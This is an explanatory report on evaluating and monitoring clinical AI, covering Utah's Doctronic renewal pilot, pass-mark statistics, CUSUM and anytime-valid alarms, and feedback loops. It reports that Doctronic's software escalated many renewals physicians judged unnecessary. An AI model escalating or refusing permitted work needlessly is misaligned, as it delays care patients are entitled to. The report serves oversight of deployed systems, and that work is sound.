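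The change matters because a good overall result can hide poor results in one group of cases, as it did with the head-CT tool's postoperative bleeds. If physicians rejected three of 10 blood thinner renewals but one of the 240 others, overall agreement would still be 98.4%. With 250 reviews of blood thinners alone, the high rejection rate would be obvious.

A more serious weakness is that the signed agreement sets no minimum for how often physicians must agree with Doctronic's software, although the company must report how often they do. Completing 250 reviews shows how much evidence the state has, but not whether it is good. Officials therefore have to choose the standard after seeing the results, when Doctronic, and perhaps the state, has reasons to want the pilot to continue.

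### How often a gate passes the wrong system

Legion's first gate has a definite pass mark, so its strictness can be calculated. Agreement above 98% in 250 requests allows at most four disagreements, since five would be exactly 98%. Let d be the true rate of disagreement, and suppose the requests are independent. The chance of passing is then the chance of seeing four disagreements or fewer:

P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) dᵏ (1 − d)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

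A system whose true agreement is 97% passes about 13% of the time. One at 98% passes 44% of the time, and one at 99% passes 89%. If the state wants to admit systems at 99% and keep out those at 97%, it will wrongly reject roughly one in nine of the 99% systems and wrongly admit roughly one in eight of the 97% systems.

The table compares Legion's gate with three alternatives.

| Requests reviewed | Disagreements allowed | Chance of passing at 97% true agreement | At 98% | At 99% |
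|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 2% | 12% | 54% |
| 250 (Legion) | 4 | 13% | 44% | 89% |
| 500 | 9 | 7% | 46% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 2% | 47% | Over 99% |

Lowering the number of disagreements allowed from four to two keeps out nearly all the 97% systems, but it also rejects almost half of the 99% systems. Only a larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake. A system exactly at the 98% threshold passes a little less than half the time, whatever the sample size.

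Passing is also weaker evidence than the pass mark suggests. If a system passes with four disagreements, we can be 95% confident only that its true agreement is above about 96.4%. To show with the same confidence that it is above 98%, the state could allow just one disagreement in 250, and a system whose true agreement is 99% would then pass only 29% of the time.

Legion's second gate is much stricter. It requires agreement above 99% in 1,000 requests, which allows at most nine disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 98% would pass about once in 200 attempts, and one with a true rate of 99% would pass 46% of the time. A company would need a system with a true rate of about 99.5% to be fairly sure of passing.

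This second gate would almost certainly stop a system that agrees with physicians 97% of the time and passed the first gate by luck, but only after it had handled 1,000 requests without prior approval. A physician would have decided about 30 of those differently. Some of the 30 would be unnecessary escalations, and in others the patient would already have collected the drug. The first gate therefore has to be strict enough on its own to protect the patients in phase two.

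A gate also needs a rule about second attempts. If a company could collect 250 new requests after each failure, a 97% system would have a 34% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

Nolla's gate is looser, perhaps reasonably, since HealthDay gives redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects of the drugs involved. With 100 patients and a 95% pass mark, a system whose true agreement rate is 90% passes about 6% of the time, and one at 93% passes 29% of the time. The state's description refers to "hundreds of cases," which would make the test more reliable. The requirement of no missed hard stops is stricter when more patients should trigger one. If ten of the first 100 should, a system that misses one in ten hard stops still has a 35% chance of missing none.

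All these figures are valid only if the requests are independent. One strict physician or one troublesome drug can produce a cluster of disagreements, and 250 requests then provide less information than 250 independent ones would.

### Doctronic's first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results the state released after five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

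For every 1,000 requests, this means:

- 720 recommended renewals, of which physicians accepted about 655 and questioned about 65
- 280 escalations, of which physicians considered about 193 appropriate and 87 unnecessary

If both kinds of disagreement count, the software and the physicians agreed on about 85% of requests. More than half of the disagreements were unnecessary escalations, which take time but leave the decision with a physician. The 65 questioned renewals matter more for the gate, because in phase two the software would have sent them to a pharmacy before a physician could ask for the missing result.

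TechTarget does not report the number of cases, and a percentage without a count cannot show whether a system has met a threshold. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. With 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%.

Still, 91% is far below the pass marks that the state set for other companies. A system with a true rate of 91% would have about a one in a million chance of passing Legion's first gate and a 10% chance of meeting Nolla's 95% mark in 100 patients. It is also much lower than the 99.2% that Doctronic cited in its proposal, which was how often its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in its own study of 500 urgent-care visits. That study was weak evidence for this use because urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs.

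The disagreements don't seem to have been dangerous. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had analysed them with a published risk scale and that all fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk." Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is encouraging, but a physician was still approving every renewal at that stage, so the absence of incidents reflects the physician's checks as well as the software. An outside team that tried to misuse the software also found potential vulnerabilities, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

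In April 2026 the pilot was still in phase one, with physicians reviewing each recommendation, and the five-month results describe the same arrangement. In October the state's FAQ gave the rule for advancing a medication group but did not report that any had advanced. Doctronic's first twelve-month term ended that month, and the state had to decide on any extension.

### Why agreement is not correctness

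A physician and the software can agree and both be wrong. In Doctronic's pilot, the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the physicians would not know about it either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a record of dispensed drugs may leave out, including kidney function, blood pressure trends, a recent pregnancy, and a hospital note saying a doctor had stopped the drug.

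Agreement also depends on how carefully the physician checks. Suppose that 3% of a system's decisions are wrong and that reviewers never object to a correct one. The system then takes Legion's first gate with three different groups of reviewers:

| Share of errors the reviewers catch | Agreement they report on average | Chance that the system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0% | 13% |
| 60% | 98.2% | 53% |
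| 30% | 99.1% | 92% |

The system is the same in every row, but it appears to perform better as the reviewers get worse, so a gate of this kind is easiest to pass when the reviewers are least reliable. This is a risk in practice because clinicians tend to accept a recommendation they have already seen. Doctronic's agreement requires the reviewing physicians to have a Utah licence but not to be independent of the company. Nolla's arrangement is better in this respect, because a physician chosen by the state medical board oversees the reviews.

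When a reviewer disagrees with the software, that doesn't prove the software is wrong. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reported that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with each other. This makes the 91% agreement rate look better, because some of the disagreement may come from differences between physicians.

It also raises a doubt about Legion's higher pass marks. Suppose two physicians agree 91% of the time because each is right in 95.3% of cases and their mistakes are independent. A perfect system would then agree with either of them only 95.3% of the time, and would have less than a 1% chance of passing Legion's first gate. Psychiatric renewals may well be more clear-cut. But where physicians often differ from each other, agreement with the software above 98% suggests that they are following its recommendation.

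A hospital can separate these explanations by changing how some reviews work. For a random share of requests, two physicians could each decide from the patient's full record before seeing the recommendation. How often they agree with each other gives a realistic standard for the software. The hospital could also add archived requests with known errors to the queue, measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, and report it beside the agreement rate. A third physician would still have to decide which side was right in any disagreement.

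### Weighting disagreements by harm

Legion's published pass marks apply to the rate at which a system agrees with physicians, which counts every disagreement equally. A hypothetical system that disagreed with physicians on eight of 250 requests, each time by escalating a vitamin D refill it could have renewed, would fail with 96.8% agreement. Another that disagreed on only two of 250, but both times renewed a blood thinner for someone who had reported signs of bleeding, would pass with 99.2%.

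A single score could correct this by weighting each disagreement in proportion to the harm it could do, but many harmless cases could still offset one terrible decision. Separate limits for each level of harm are easier to check. For 250 requests, a hospital might allow no disagreements that could cause serious harm, two that could cause moderate harm and fifteen minor ones. It would set a different limit for unnecessary escalations, because they mainly take up staff time.

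Nolla's ban on missed hard stops is a simple version of this. Utah could build a fuller one, since Doctronic's disagreements are already graded by risk. Those grades came from the company's own analysis, so someone else should grade at least a sample before a gate relies on them. Even then, a clean record over 250 cases is consistent with a true rate of about 1.2%. Drugs for which that is too high should stay in phase one or off the list.

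### When the model changes

When a system passes physician review, the result applies to the version the physicians reviewed. Doctronic's agreement allows for a system that learns, with regular updates to its safety settings and feedback loops that bring clinical outcomes into the model's training. But the agreement counts patients towards each phase and has no rule for returning to phase one after the model changes.

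This can hide a decline even before the software reaches the gate. Suppose physicians disagree with the software once in its first 150 requests, the developer then retrains it, and physicians disagree with the new version three times in the next 100. The total of four disagreements in 250 requests would pass Legion's gate, but the version that goes on to act alone has an agreement rate of 97%.

Doctronic's unnecessary escalations are another reason for change. The state called the software's caution appropriate but said that reducing it would eventually improve access. Of every 1,000 requests, the software renewed 720, escalated 87 needlessly and correctly escalated 193. If Doctronic adjusted the software to approve the 87, renewals would rise to about 807, but it might also approve some of the 193. Earlier reviews of the 720 renewals would provide no evidence about those requests.

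In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary reported by TechTarget, the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns about "scope creep," in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool faced at first. A gate can guard against this if its rules list in advance the changes that bring it back. A retrained model, a new class of drug, a change in the questions patients answer and a lower threshold for renewal should all return the affected requests to approval before dispatch. A corrected spelling mistake on the screen should not, because a company that faced another 250 reviews for every small repair would have a reason to put off repairs.

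### The medical board's case for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the software went live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a clinician checks for side effects and new drug interactions, adjusts the dose and asks whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without this review may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

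State officials replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that practising medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the software's questions covered the matters the board had listed, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

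The reply was a fair answer to the fear of unsupervised prescribing in April, provided the physicians were checking carefully. It didn't settle whether phase two would be safe. The promise to act on missed benchmarks was also weak because the signed agreement set no pass mark.

An agreement rate also can't resolve the board's point about reassessment, because the software can only renew or escalate, and the reviewer judges whether renewal is acceptable. Both may approve a blood pressure drug that is safe but no longer the best choice. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* quotes Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, on a related problem: a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it. The software asks about symptoms, but nobody has yet shown how well it handles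 the answers compared with a clinician during a visit.

According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello also objected that there was little evidence from before the launch and no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. Doctronic's terms of service also disclaimed liability. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other care, so automatic renewal could remove one of the few occasions when some people see a doctor.

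The state has since acted on several of these criticisms. It published the five-month results, started an outside evaluation and removed butalbital and flecainide (a drug for irregular heart rhythms) from Doctronic's drug list. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic delete a clause disclaiming liability for malpractice. The medical board now has a working group that reviews proposals, and the state lists Mello among its health care AI advisers. These changes, which came after the software was in use, make the original objections look reasonable.

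To justify letting Doctronic work without patients' full medical records, the memorandum also states that the drug list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it recommends current laboratory values before the software renews three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test for people taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Physicians also cited missing laboratory results among their reasons for questioning renewals. For such drugs, blocking every renewal until the result is on file would be safer than relying on a high agreement rate.

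### The case for access

Requiring a physician to check every renewal first can also interrupt treatment. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and says a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone whose prescription runs out while waiting may stop taking the drug. The supply of clinicians may shrink, too. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at Intermountain Health, a large Utah hospital group, predicts that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035.

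The state also argues that critics compare the software with an ideal visit rather than with usual practice. Busy clinics often renew long-term drugs from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The memorandum concedes that this comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a full record helps most in long-term illness.

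It is not yet known how much the pilot improves access. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, but many people stop taking their medicines for reasons that easier renewal would not change. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that it had only anecdotal evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. The office could start measuring in phase one by recording how many patients had run out of a drug before they used the service and whether they kept taking it afterwards.

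The access argument is also weaker at the first gate than it seems, because patients in phase one can still get their drugs through the service once a physician approves. If a review takes two minutes, another 250 reviews would add about eight hours of physician time. That is little time for a more reliable test, so the state could use larger samples and stricter pass marks than it has.

Checking every renewal is harder to justify at full scale. If the service handled 100,000 renewals a month, spending two minutes checking each one would occupy about 20 full-time physicians, and a state with a shortage could make better use of them. This is a good reason to reduce checking once a version has passed a demanding gate. After that, a 10% sample will include only one in ten of the remaining errors, and the physician who reviews it will miss some of those.

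## Setting the alarm for a running system

Once a system has passed its gate and staff check fewer cases, the hospital depends on an alarm to detect a decline in performance. An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong, or long after the trouble began. Most ways of reducing one fault make the other worse, so whoever sets the alarm has to decide how many false alarms and how long a delay the hospital can accept.

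### What to watch

A hospital can watch five kinds of signal. The ones that arrive soonest are generally the weakest evidence of harm.

| Signal | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or scanner settings | At once | They can change without harm, and harm can occur without a change in them |
| Outputs, such as the share of scans flagged | At once | A rise may only mean that patients are sicker |
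| Overrides by staff | Hours or days | Less vigilant staff override less |
| Errors in checked cases | Days to months | Errors in unchecked cases do not count |
| Patient outcomes | Weeks to years | Many things besides the system affect them |

A change in inputs can be a poor predictor of harm, although monitoring inputs is attractive because it needs no labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then gave it digits that they had blurred, shifted sideways or scribbled over with a zigzag. A person could see all three changes, but only the shift, arguably the mildest to the human eye, consistently raised the error rate beyond the 10% tolerance they had set.

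A model's performance can also fall while its inputs look the same. If a resistant infection spreads through a hospital, patients with the same vital signs as last year's patients may deteriorate more often. A sepsis alert would then underestimate their risk, but a monitor of its inputs would show no change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* therefore proposes separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance, each with a stated error rate. A change in inputs is a good reason to label more cases quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone is at risk.

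The override rate depends on the share of errors staff catch as well as how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases and staff catch 60% of the errors, they override 1.2% of its outputs. If the error rate doubles to 4% while the catch rate falls to 30%, they still override 1.2%.

Outcomes matter most to patients, but they arrive late and are hard to interpret. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can stay accurate but stop helping patients because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. A model can also lose accuracy without causing harm if clinicians learn to ignore its worst predictions. Without a comparison group, a rise in deaths doesn't show that the model caused it.

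The main alarm is best based on errors in cases where the hospital has established the true answer, preferably in a random sample. Staff can use the other signals to decide where to look.

### Why repeated tests mislead

A safety team might test the error rate every month at the 5% significance level. Even if the system never changes, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, if the tests are independent. With weekly tests, it is 93%.

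Pooling all the data collected so far doesn't remove the problem. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas kept recalculating an ordinary confidence bound as observations came in. Any single calculation had the intended 10% chance of error, but the chance that at least one was wrong soon rose above 10%.

The team could make each test stricter, but would then miss more real problems. If a hospital labels 500 cases a month and accepts an error rate of 2%, a test at the 5% level sounds the alarm at 16 errors in a month and detects a doubling of the error rate in about 85% of full months. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole year near 5%, each test would have to use a level of about 0.4%. The alarm would then sound at 20 errors and detect the doubling in only about 53% of full months.

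### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every labelled case. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories used it for quality control before hospitals applied it to surgery. The hospital chooses an acceptable error rate, here 2%, and an unacceptable one, here 4%. The acceptable rate comes from the quality guarantee. The unacceptable rate depends on how much harm errors do, and for a detection tool it should be well below the error rate at which clinicians would do better without the tool.

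The chart then works as follows:

1. The sum starts at zero.
2. Each error adds 0.693.
3. Each correct case subtracts 0.0206, but the sum never falls below zero.
4. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a fixed height, such as 4.

If the first 40 cases are correct, the sum stays at zero. An error in case 41 raises it to 0.69, and 20 correct cases bring it down to 0.28. A second error raises it to 0.97. If the next 48 cases are correct, it returns to zero.

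The two scores measure how much each result favours the unacceptable rate over the acceptable one. An error is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. A correct case is slightly less likely (0.96 compared with 0.98), and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.0206. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the general formula:

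Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

where Cₜ is the sum after case t and Wₜ is the score for that case. The floor at zero stops a long good record from cancelling out a recent run of errors. It takes 34 correct cases to offset one error, so the sum tends to climb whenever the true error rate is above about 2.9%.

### False alarms against delay

The height of the alarm determines the average time between false alarms and the average time it takes to respond. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* calls both of these average run lengths. The statistician Abraham Wald's approximation gives the values below for the 2% and 4% example. Extra errors are those beyond the 2% that the hospital accepts.

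| Alarm height | Labelled cases between false alarms | Delay after a rise to 4%, in labelled cases | Extra errors if staff label every case | Extra errors if staff label one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,500 | 260 | 5 | 52 |
| 4 | 7,800 | 380 | 8 | 76 |
| 5 | 22,400 | 505 | 10 | 101 |

The approximation assumes that the sum lands exactly on the alarm height, but the last error usually pushes it above that height. The true intervals are therefore somewhat longer, so a hospital should simulate its own chart before setting the height.

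With 500 labelled cases a month, a CUSUM alarm set at 4 sounds falsely about once every 16 months. Over a year, the chance of a false alarm is roughly even, much like that of the monthly test at 5%. But the CUSUM detects a doubling faster. The monthly test would take about 580 cases on average, because it runs only at the end of the month and may then miss the doubling.

The share of cases that staff label has a much larger effect. If they label one case in ten, 3,800 patients pass through the system before 380 labelled cases accumulate, and the extra errors rise from about 8 to about 76. No alarm height in the table comes close to offsetting that increase.

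When few cases are labelled, the sensible height for the alarm also changes. In another invented example, the system deteriorates about once every 20,000 cases. If staff label every case, lowering the alarm from 4 to 3 prevents about 2.4 errors over those 20,000 cases but adds five false alarms. If they label one case in ten, the lower alarm prevents about 24 errors and adds about one false alarm every 38,000 cases. By this calculation, hospitals with few labels should accept weaker evidence before they act, although they may be inclined to demand strong evidence.

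The delay also depends on how bad the deterioration is. If the error rate jumps to 8%, an alarm set at 4 sounds after about 100 labelled cases, but if the rate creeps up to 2.5%, the alarm takes about 2,200. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of a different kind of alarm also shrinks as the increase in errors grows. A smaller deterioration can still do more harm before the alarm sounds. Patients suffer about 6 extra errors at 8% and about 11 at 2.5%, because the smaller problem lasts so much longer.

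### Adjusting for risk

An alarm can also sound because the mix of patients has changed. Suppose a tool is wrong on 1% of ordinary scans and 10% of postoperative ones. If 11% of scans are postoperative, the tool's overall error rate is about 2%. If a new surgical unit raises that share to 33%, the error rate rises to about 4%, even though the tool is no worse on either kind of scan.

Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, dealt with this problem in surgery, where some surgeons operate on much sicker patients than others. Their chart gives each case its own scores, which depend on p, the expected chance of a bad result. To detect a doubling of the odds, the scores are:

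- error: log(2 / (1 + p))
- correct case: log(1 / (1 + p))

For an ordinary scan with a 1% expected chance of error, an error adds 0.683 and a correct case subtracts 0.010. For a postoperative scan with a 10% chance, an error adds 0.598 and a correct case subtracts 0.095. Errors count slightly less on hard cases than on ordinary ones, and correct answers count nearly ten times as much.

*Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives a fitted model for deaths after heart surgery, based on the Parsonnet score, which summarises a patient's risk before the operation. In this model, a patient with a score of 0 has a 2.5% chance of dying and one with a score of 30 has a 20% chance. When a patient survives, the chart's running sum falls by 0.184 if the score was 30 and by 0.024 if it was 0.

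In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) used simulation to compare the risk-adjusted CUSUM chart with the variable life-adjusted display, a popular graph of expected minus actual deaths. The CUSUM chart detected changes better, and they recommended running it in the background even where surgeons prefer the variable life-adjusted display.

Risk adjustment can hide an important problem. In the example with the new surgical unit, twice as many patients suffer an error, but the adjusted chart raises no alarm because the tool is no worse on scans of the same kind. A hospital should run both charts. If only the unadjusted chart raises an alarm, the tool probably hasn't deteriorated, but the hospital is now using it on patients for whom it works badly. The expected risks also have to come from a fixed model. If a learning system supplied its own, its errors would count for less whenever a retrained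 version predicted more of them.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM will eventually sound a false alarm if it runs for long enough. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance that a false alarm ever happens, whether staff look at the results every hour or once a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas build one from two confidence bounds:

1. Before release, the hospital tests the system on labelled cases and calculates an upper bound on its normal error rate.
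2. It adds a tolerance, the largest increase it is willing to ignore.
3. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower bound on the average error rate since release. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability.
4. The alarm sounds when the lower bound rises above the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds even if the patient population keeps changing, as long as the cases are independent. But the margins can be wide. In one simulation, 1,000 test cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the normal error rate, and the tolerance added another 5 points. An alarm with those margins would be useless for a tool whose error rate should stay near 2%.

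A second way to get the same protection is to treat the evidence as a bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 2%. Each error doubles her money, and each correct case multiplies it by about 0.98. If the claim is true, these bets are fair or unfavourable to her, so her chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. For α = 5%, the alarm sounds when she reaches 20 units.

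This is nearly the same calculation as the CUSUM if the multipliers are converted to logarithms. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, that of the other multiplier is −0.0206, and that of 20 is 3.0. But the gambler's running total can fall below zero, which the CUSUM's can't. A CUSUM with an alarm at 3 gives a false alarm about every 2,500 cases, while the bet has at most a 5% chance of ever giving one.

That protection delays the alarm when a good system gets worse. After 1,000 cases at an error rate of 2%, the gambler typically has less than a five-hundredth of a unit left. If the rate then rises to 4%, she needs about 1,200 more cases to reach 20 units, while the CUSUM needs 260 to raise an alarm. The lower bound on average performance has the same weakness. If a system runs at 2% for 10,000 cases and then at 4%, its average error rate takes another 10,000 cases to reach 3%.

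Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every case and sound the alarm when any of the tests crosses its threshold. This guarantees an average of at least 1/α cases between false alarms, which is only 20 cases when α is 5%. To guarantee the earlier chart's average of 7,800 cases, the hospital would have to set α at about 0.013%.

None of these methods guarantees that the alarm will sound soon after a real deterioration, or that the labels are right. The CUSUM is probably the better choice for a hospital that mainly fears a sudden decline in a system that has worked well for months. The anytime-valid test is more useful in the first months after release, when the system may have been worse than expected from the start and staff will want to check the results constantly.

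*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also applies the betting rule to AI agents, using it to decide when to stop a coding agent that is likely to fail. The method learns simple warning rules from past runs, such as "the agent has repeated an action and the tool has failed". It then bets on how often the warnings appear in a new run, and intervenes when the stake has grown to 1/α. In the paper's test, it intervened in 13.64% of the runs that did not need intervention.

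Chen and colleagues assume in their guarantee that new runs resemble past runs of the same type, without systematic drift. That assumption may be reasonable for deciding whether to interrupt one run, but an alarm for a hospital system has to work when new cases stop resembling old ones. They also tested only coding agents, so their results don't show how the method would perform in medicine.

### Late and selective labels

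All the delays above are counted from when a label arrives, which may be long after the system acted. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, staff don't know that a patient has stayed out of hospital until day 30. If 500 patients leave each month, this wait adds 500 cases to the delay. With the alarm at 4, the total delay is about 880 cases, and the extra errors rise from about 8 to about 18.

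Staff can also create a false alarm by entering results as soon as they know them. They learn of a readmission the day it happens but need the full 30 days to confirm a success, so the most recent results would be mostly readmissions. Staff should add each patient's result to the chart only when the 30 days are over, even if the patient was readmitted earlier.

Selective labels are harder to fix. In a hypothetical week, the head-CT tool flags 100 of 1,000 scans. Staff check all 100 and a random 45 of the other 900, and find ten false flags and one missed bleed. The error rate among the checked scans is 11 in 145, or 7.6%. But each unflagged scan in the sample represents 20 unflagged scans, so a better estimate is 10 + 20 = 30 errors in 1,000 scans, or 3%.

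The 7.6% would also change if the department merely checked more of the unflagged scans. The weighted figure avoids this problem, but it jumps by 20 errors with each missed bleed found. A simpler approach is to run one chart for flagged scans and another for the random sample of unflagged ones, each with its own acceptable rate. The second chart will be slow to show a change unless the department labels more of those scans.

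*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists a method for telling whether a system's own predictions or an outside factor caused a shift in the data. When true labels are scarce, prediction-powered methods use a second model to predict the missing ones, and correct for its mistakes using the cases that have true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to the average error rate since release, with a limit on false alarms. A hospital would still need some true labels from every patient group it wants to protect.

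The labels may be wrong, or their meaning may change. Yousef, Attia and colleagues note that pathologists often disagree about the correct answer (*High Time for Pathology AI*, 2026). If 2% of labels are wrong at random, a system with a true error rate of 2% will appear to have one of almost 4%, so the hospital has to measure the acceptable rate with the same labelling process it will use for the alarm. Fosset and colleagues describe how international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and how models trained on the old definition then performed erratically against the new one. An alarm after such a change would be real, but the new definition would have caused it.

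### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Early treatment can cause errors in an alarm, as it did in the retrained sepsis model. When the model correctly flags a patient and doctors treat them in time, the flag looks like a false positive in the records.

The same happens with readmissions. In an invented example, a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return to hospital without extra care. Clinicians arrange early follow-up for 80 of them, which halves their risk, so only 24 of the 100 return. Because the follow-up worked, the model's positive predictive value seems to have dropped from 40% to 24%, and an alarm sounds.

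A real deterioration can then go unnoticed. Suppose the model gets worse, so that only 24 of every 100 flagged patients would return without extra care. Clinicians lose confidence in it and stop arranging follow-up. The number who return is still 24, so the chart shows no change.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment, because their outcomes show what happens without it. These patients are mostly low-risk, so the algorithm's overall error rate among them reveals little about its errors on everyone else. Its chart therefore compares patients with the same predicted risk and checks whether their actual risk has changed.

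This works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and the same values of any other recorded factors in the analysis, the choice to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. That is often doubtful, since a doctor may treat someone who looks ill. The second condition allows such choices but requires the resulting bias to stay constant. For example, patients with a predicted risk of 30% might have an actual untreated risk of 30%, while those whom doctors leave untreated have a risk of only 22%. If the risk in the untreated group rises to 32%, the hospital can still infer that the untreated risk among all these patients has risen by 10 points.

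Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations, and several results bear on learning systems.

- **Trust.** When clinicians treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50%, few high-risk patients remained untreated. If the model had deteriorated mainly for those patients, the alarm came much later. If it had deteriorated equally for low-risk patients, trust made little difference.
- **Changing habits.** If clinicians began to rely more on an unrecorded sign of illness at the moment the model deteriorated, the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%.
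- **Retraining.** After a large deterioration, a model that kept learning set off the alarm a median of 80 cases later than a locked one. After a small one, the alarm sounded less than half the time, often because the model had corrected itself first.

The absence of an alarm after a small deterioration may be good news, but only if retraining corrected the problem. Staff also cannot use the same outcomes to retrain the model and to update the chart, because the chart's false alarm rate would no longer be reliable. They therefore have to divide the labels between learning and monitoring, which slows both. The model can also drift out of calibration without any change in the patients. With one type of continually retrained model, the alarm sounded in 19% to 24% of simulations in which the patients stayed the same, although the nominal rate was 10%.

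The researchers also ran the method on records from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They locked the model and started the chart in mid-December 2019. The alarm sounded in late 2020, and the shape of the curve suggested that the change had begun in May. During the pandemic the hospital had operated on different kinds of patients, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The chart could not show which of these changes was responsible. In practice, such an alarm can take roughly half a year to sound, even when the chance of a false alarm is set as high as 20%.

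A version of the model that retrained every ten patients set off no alarm, which Feng and colleagues present as a sign that it had adapted. But they had to divide the data between retraining and monitoring, so the chart for this version started only in October 2020. The period that defined its normal performance therefore already included the early pandemic, which makes the comparison with the locked model unfair. The retrained model also scored only 0.63 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance, so its probabilities could be accurate on average without helping clinicians much.

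The obvious alternative is to randomise treatment, but a second simulation suggests that this speeds up detection only in some cases. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of monitoring a readmission model against a naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment. Three of the six partly randomised who got a follow-up appointment. This sped up detection when the model had deteriorated for patients with follow-up, because there were otherwise few of them. It slowed detection when the model had deteriorated for patients without follow-up, because it left fewer patients in that group.

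The naive chart was the fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because the model's predictive value had already dropped on release, but it was one of the slowest in some other cases. Among the six, the best methods tested whether predictions had become overconfident in any of several groups of patients. They worked about as well without randomisation, so a hospital may not need to withhold care from anyone to run its alarm. But without randomisation, the hospital must have recorded the factors that influence both treatment and outcome, and it cannot check from the data whether it has.

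### Monitoring in hospitals

*Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, a panel at the American Medical Informatics Association, states that few health systems have robust processes for continuously monitoring AI. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says that most are not yet staffed or funded to do it comprehensively. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI policy and research, reports that radiology accounted for about 76% of AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA as of December 2025, and that many of these systems run with limited monitoring.

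The institute's policy brief describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which needs neither labels nor access to the vendor's software. It runs five other models on the same head CT as the main bleed detector and measures how many agree with the detector. When agreement is low, the radiologist knows to look more carefully. A safety team could also track the average agreement from week to week and get a warning long before enough labels had arrived.

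Models can agree and all be wrong, just as a physician and the software can. If all six models learned from scans with few postoperative bleeds, they may all miss the same bleeds and still agree perfectly. A fall in agreement is a good reason to label more scans, but steady agreement is weak evidence that the detector is still safe.

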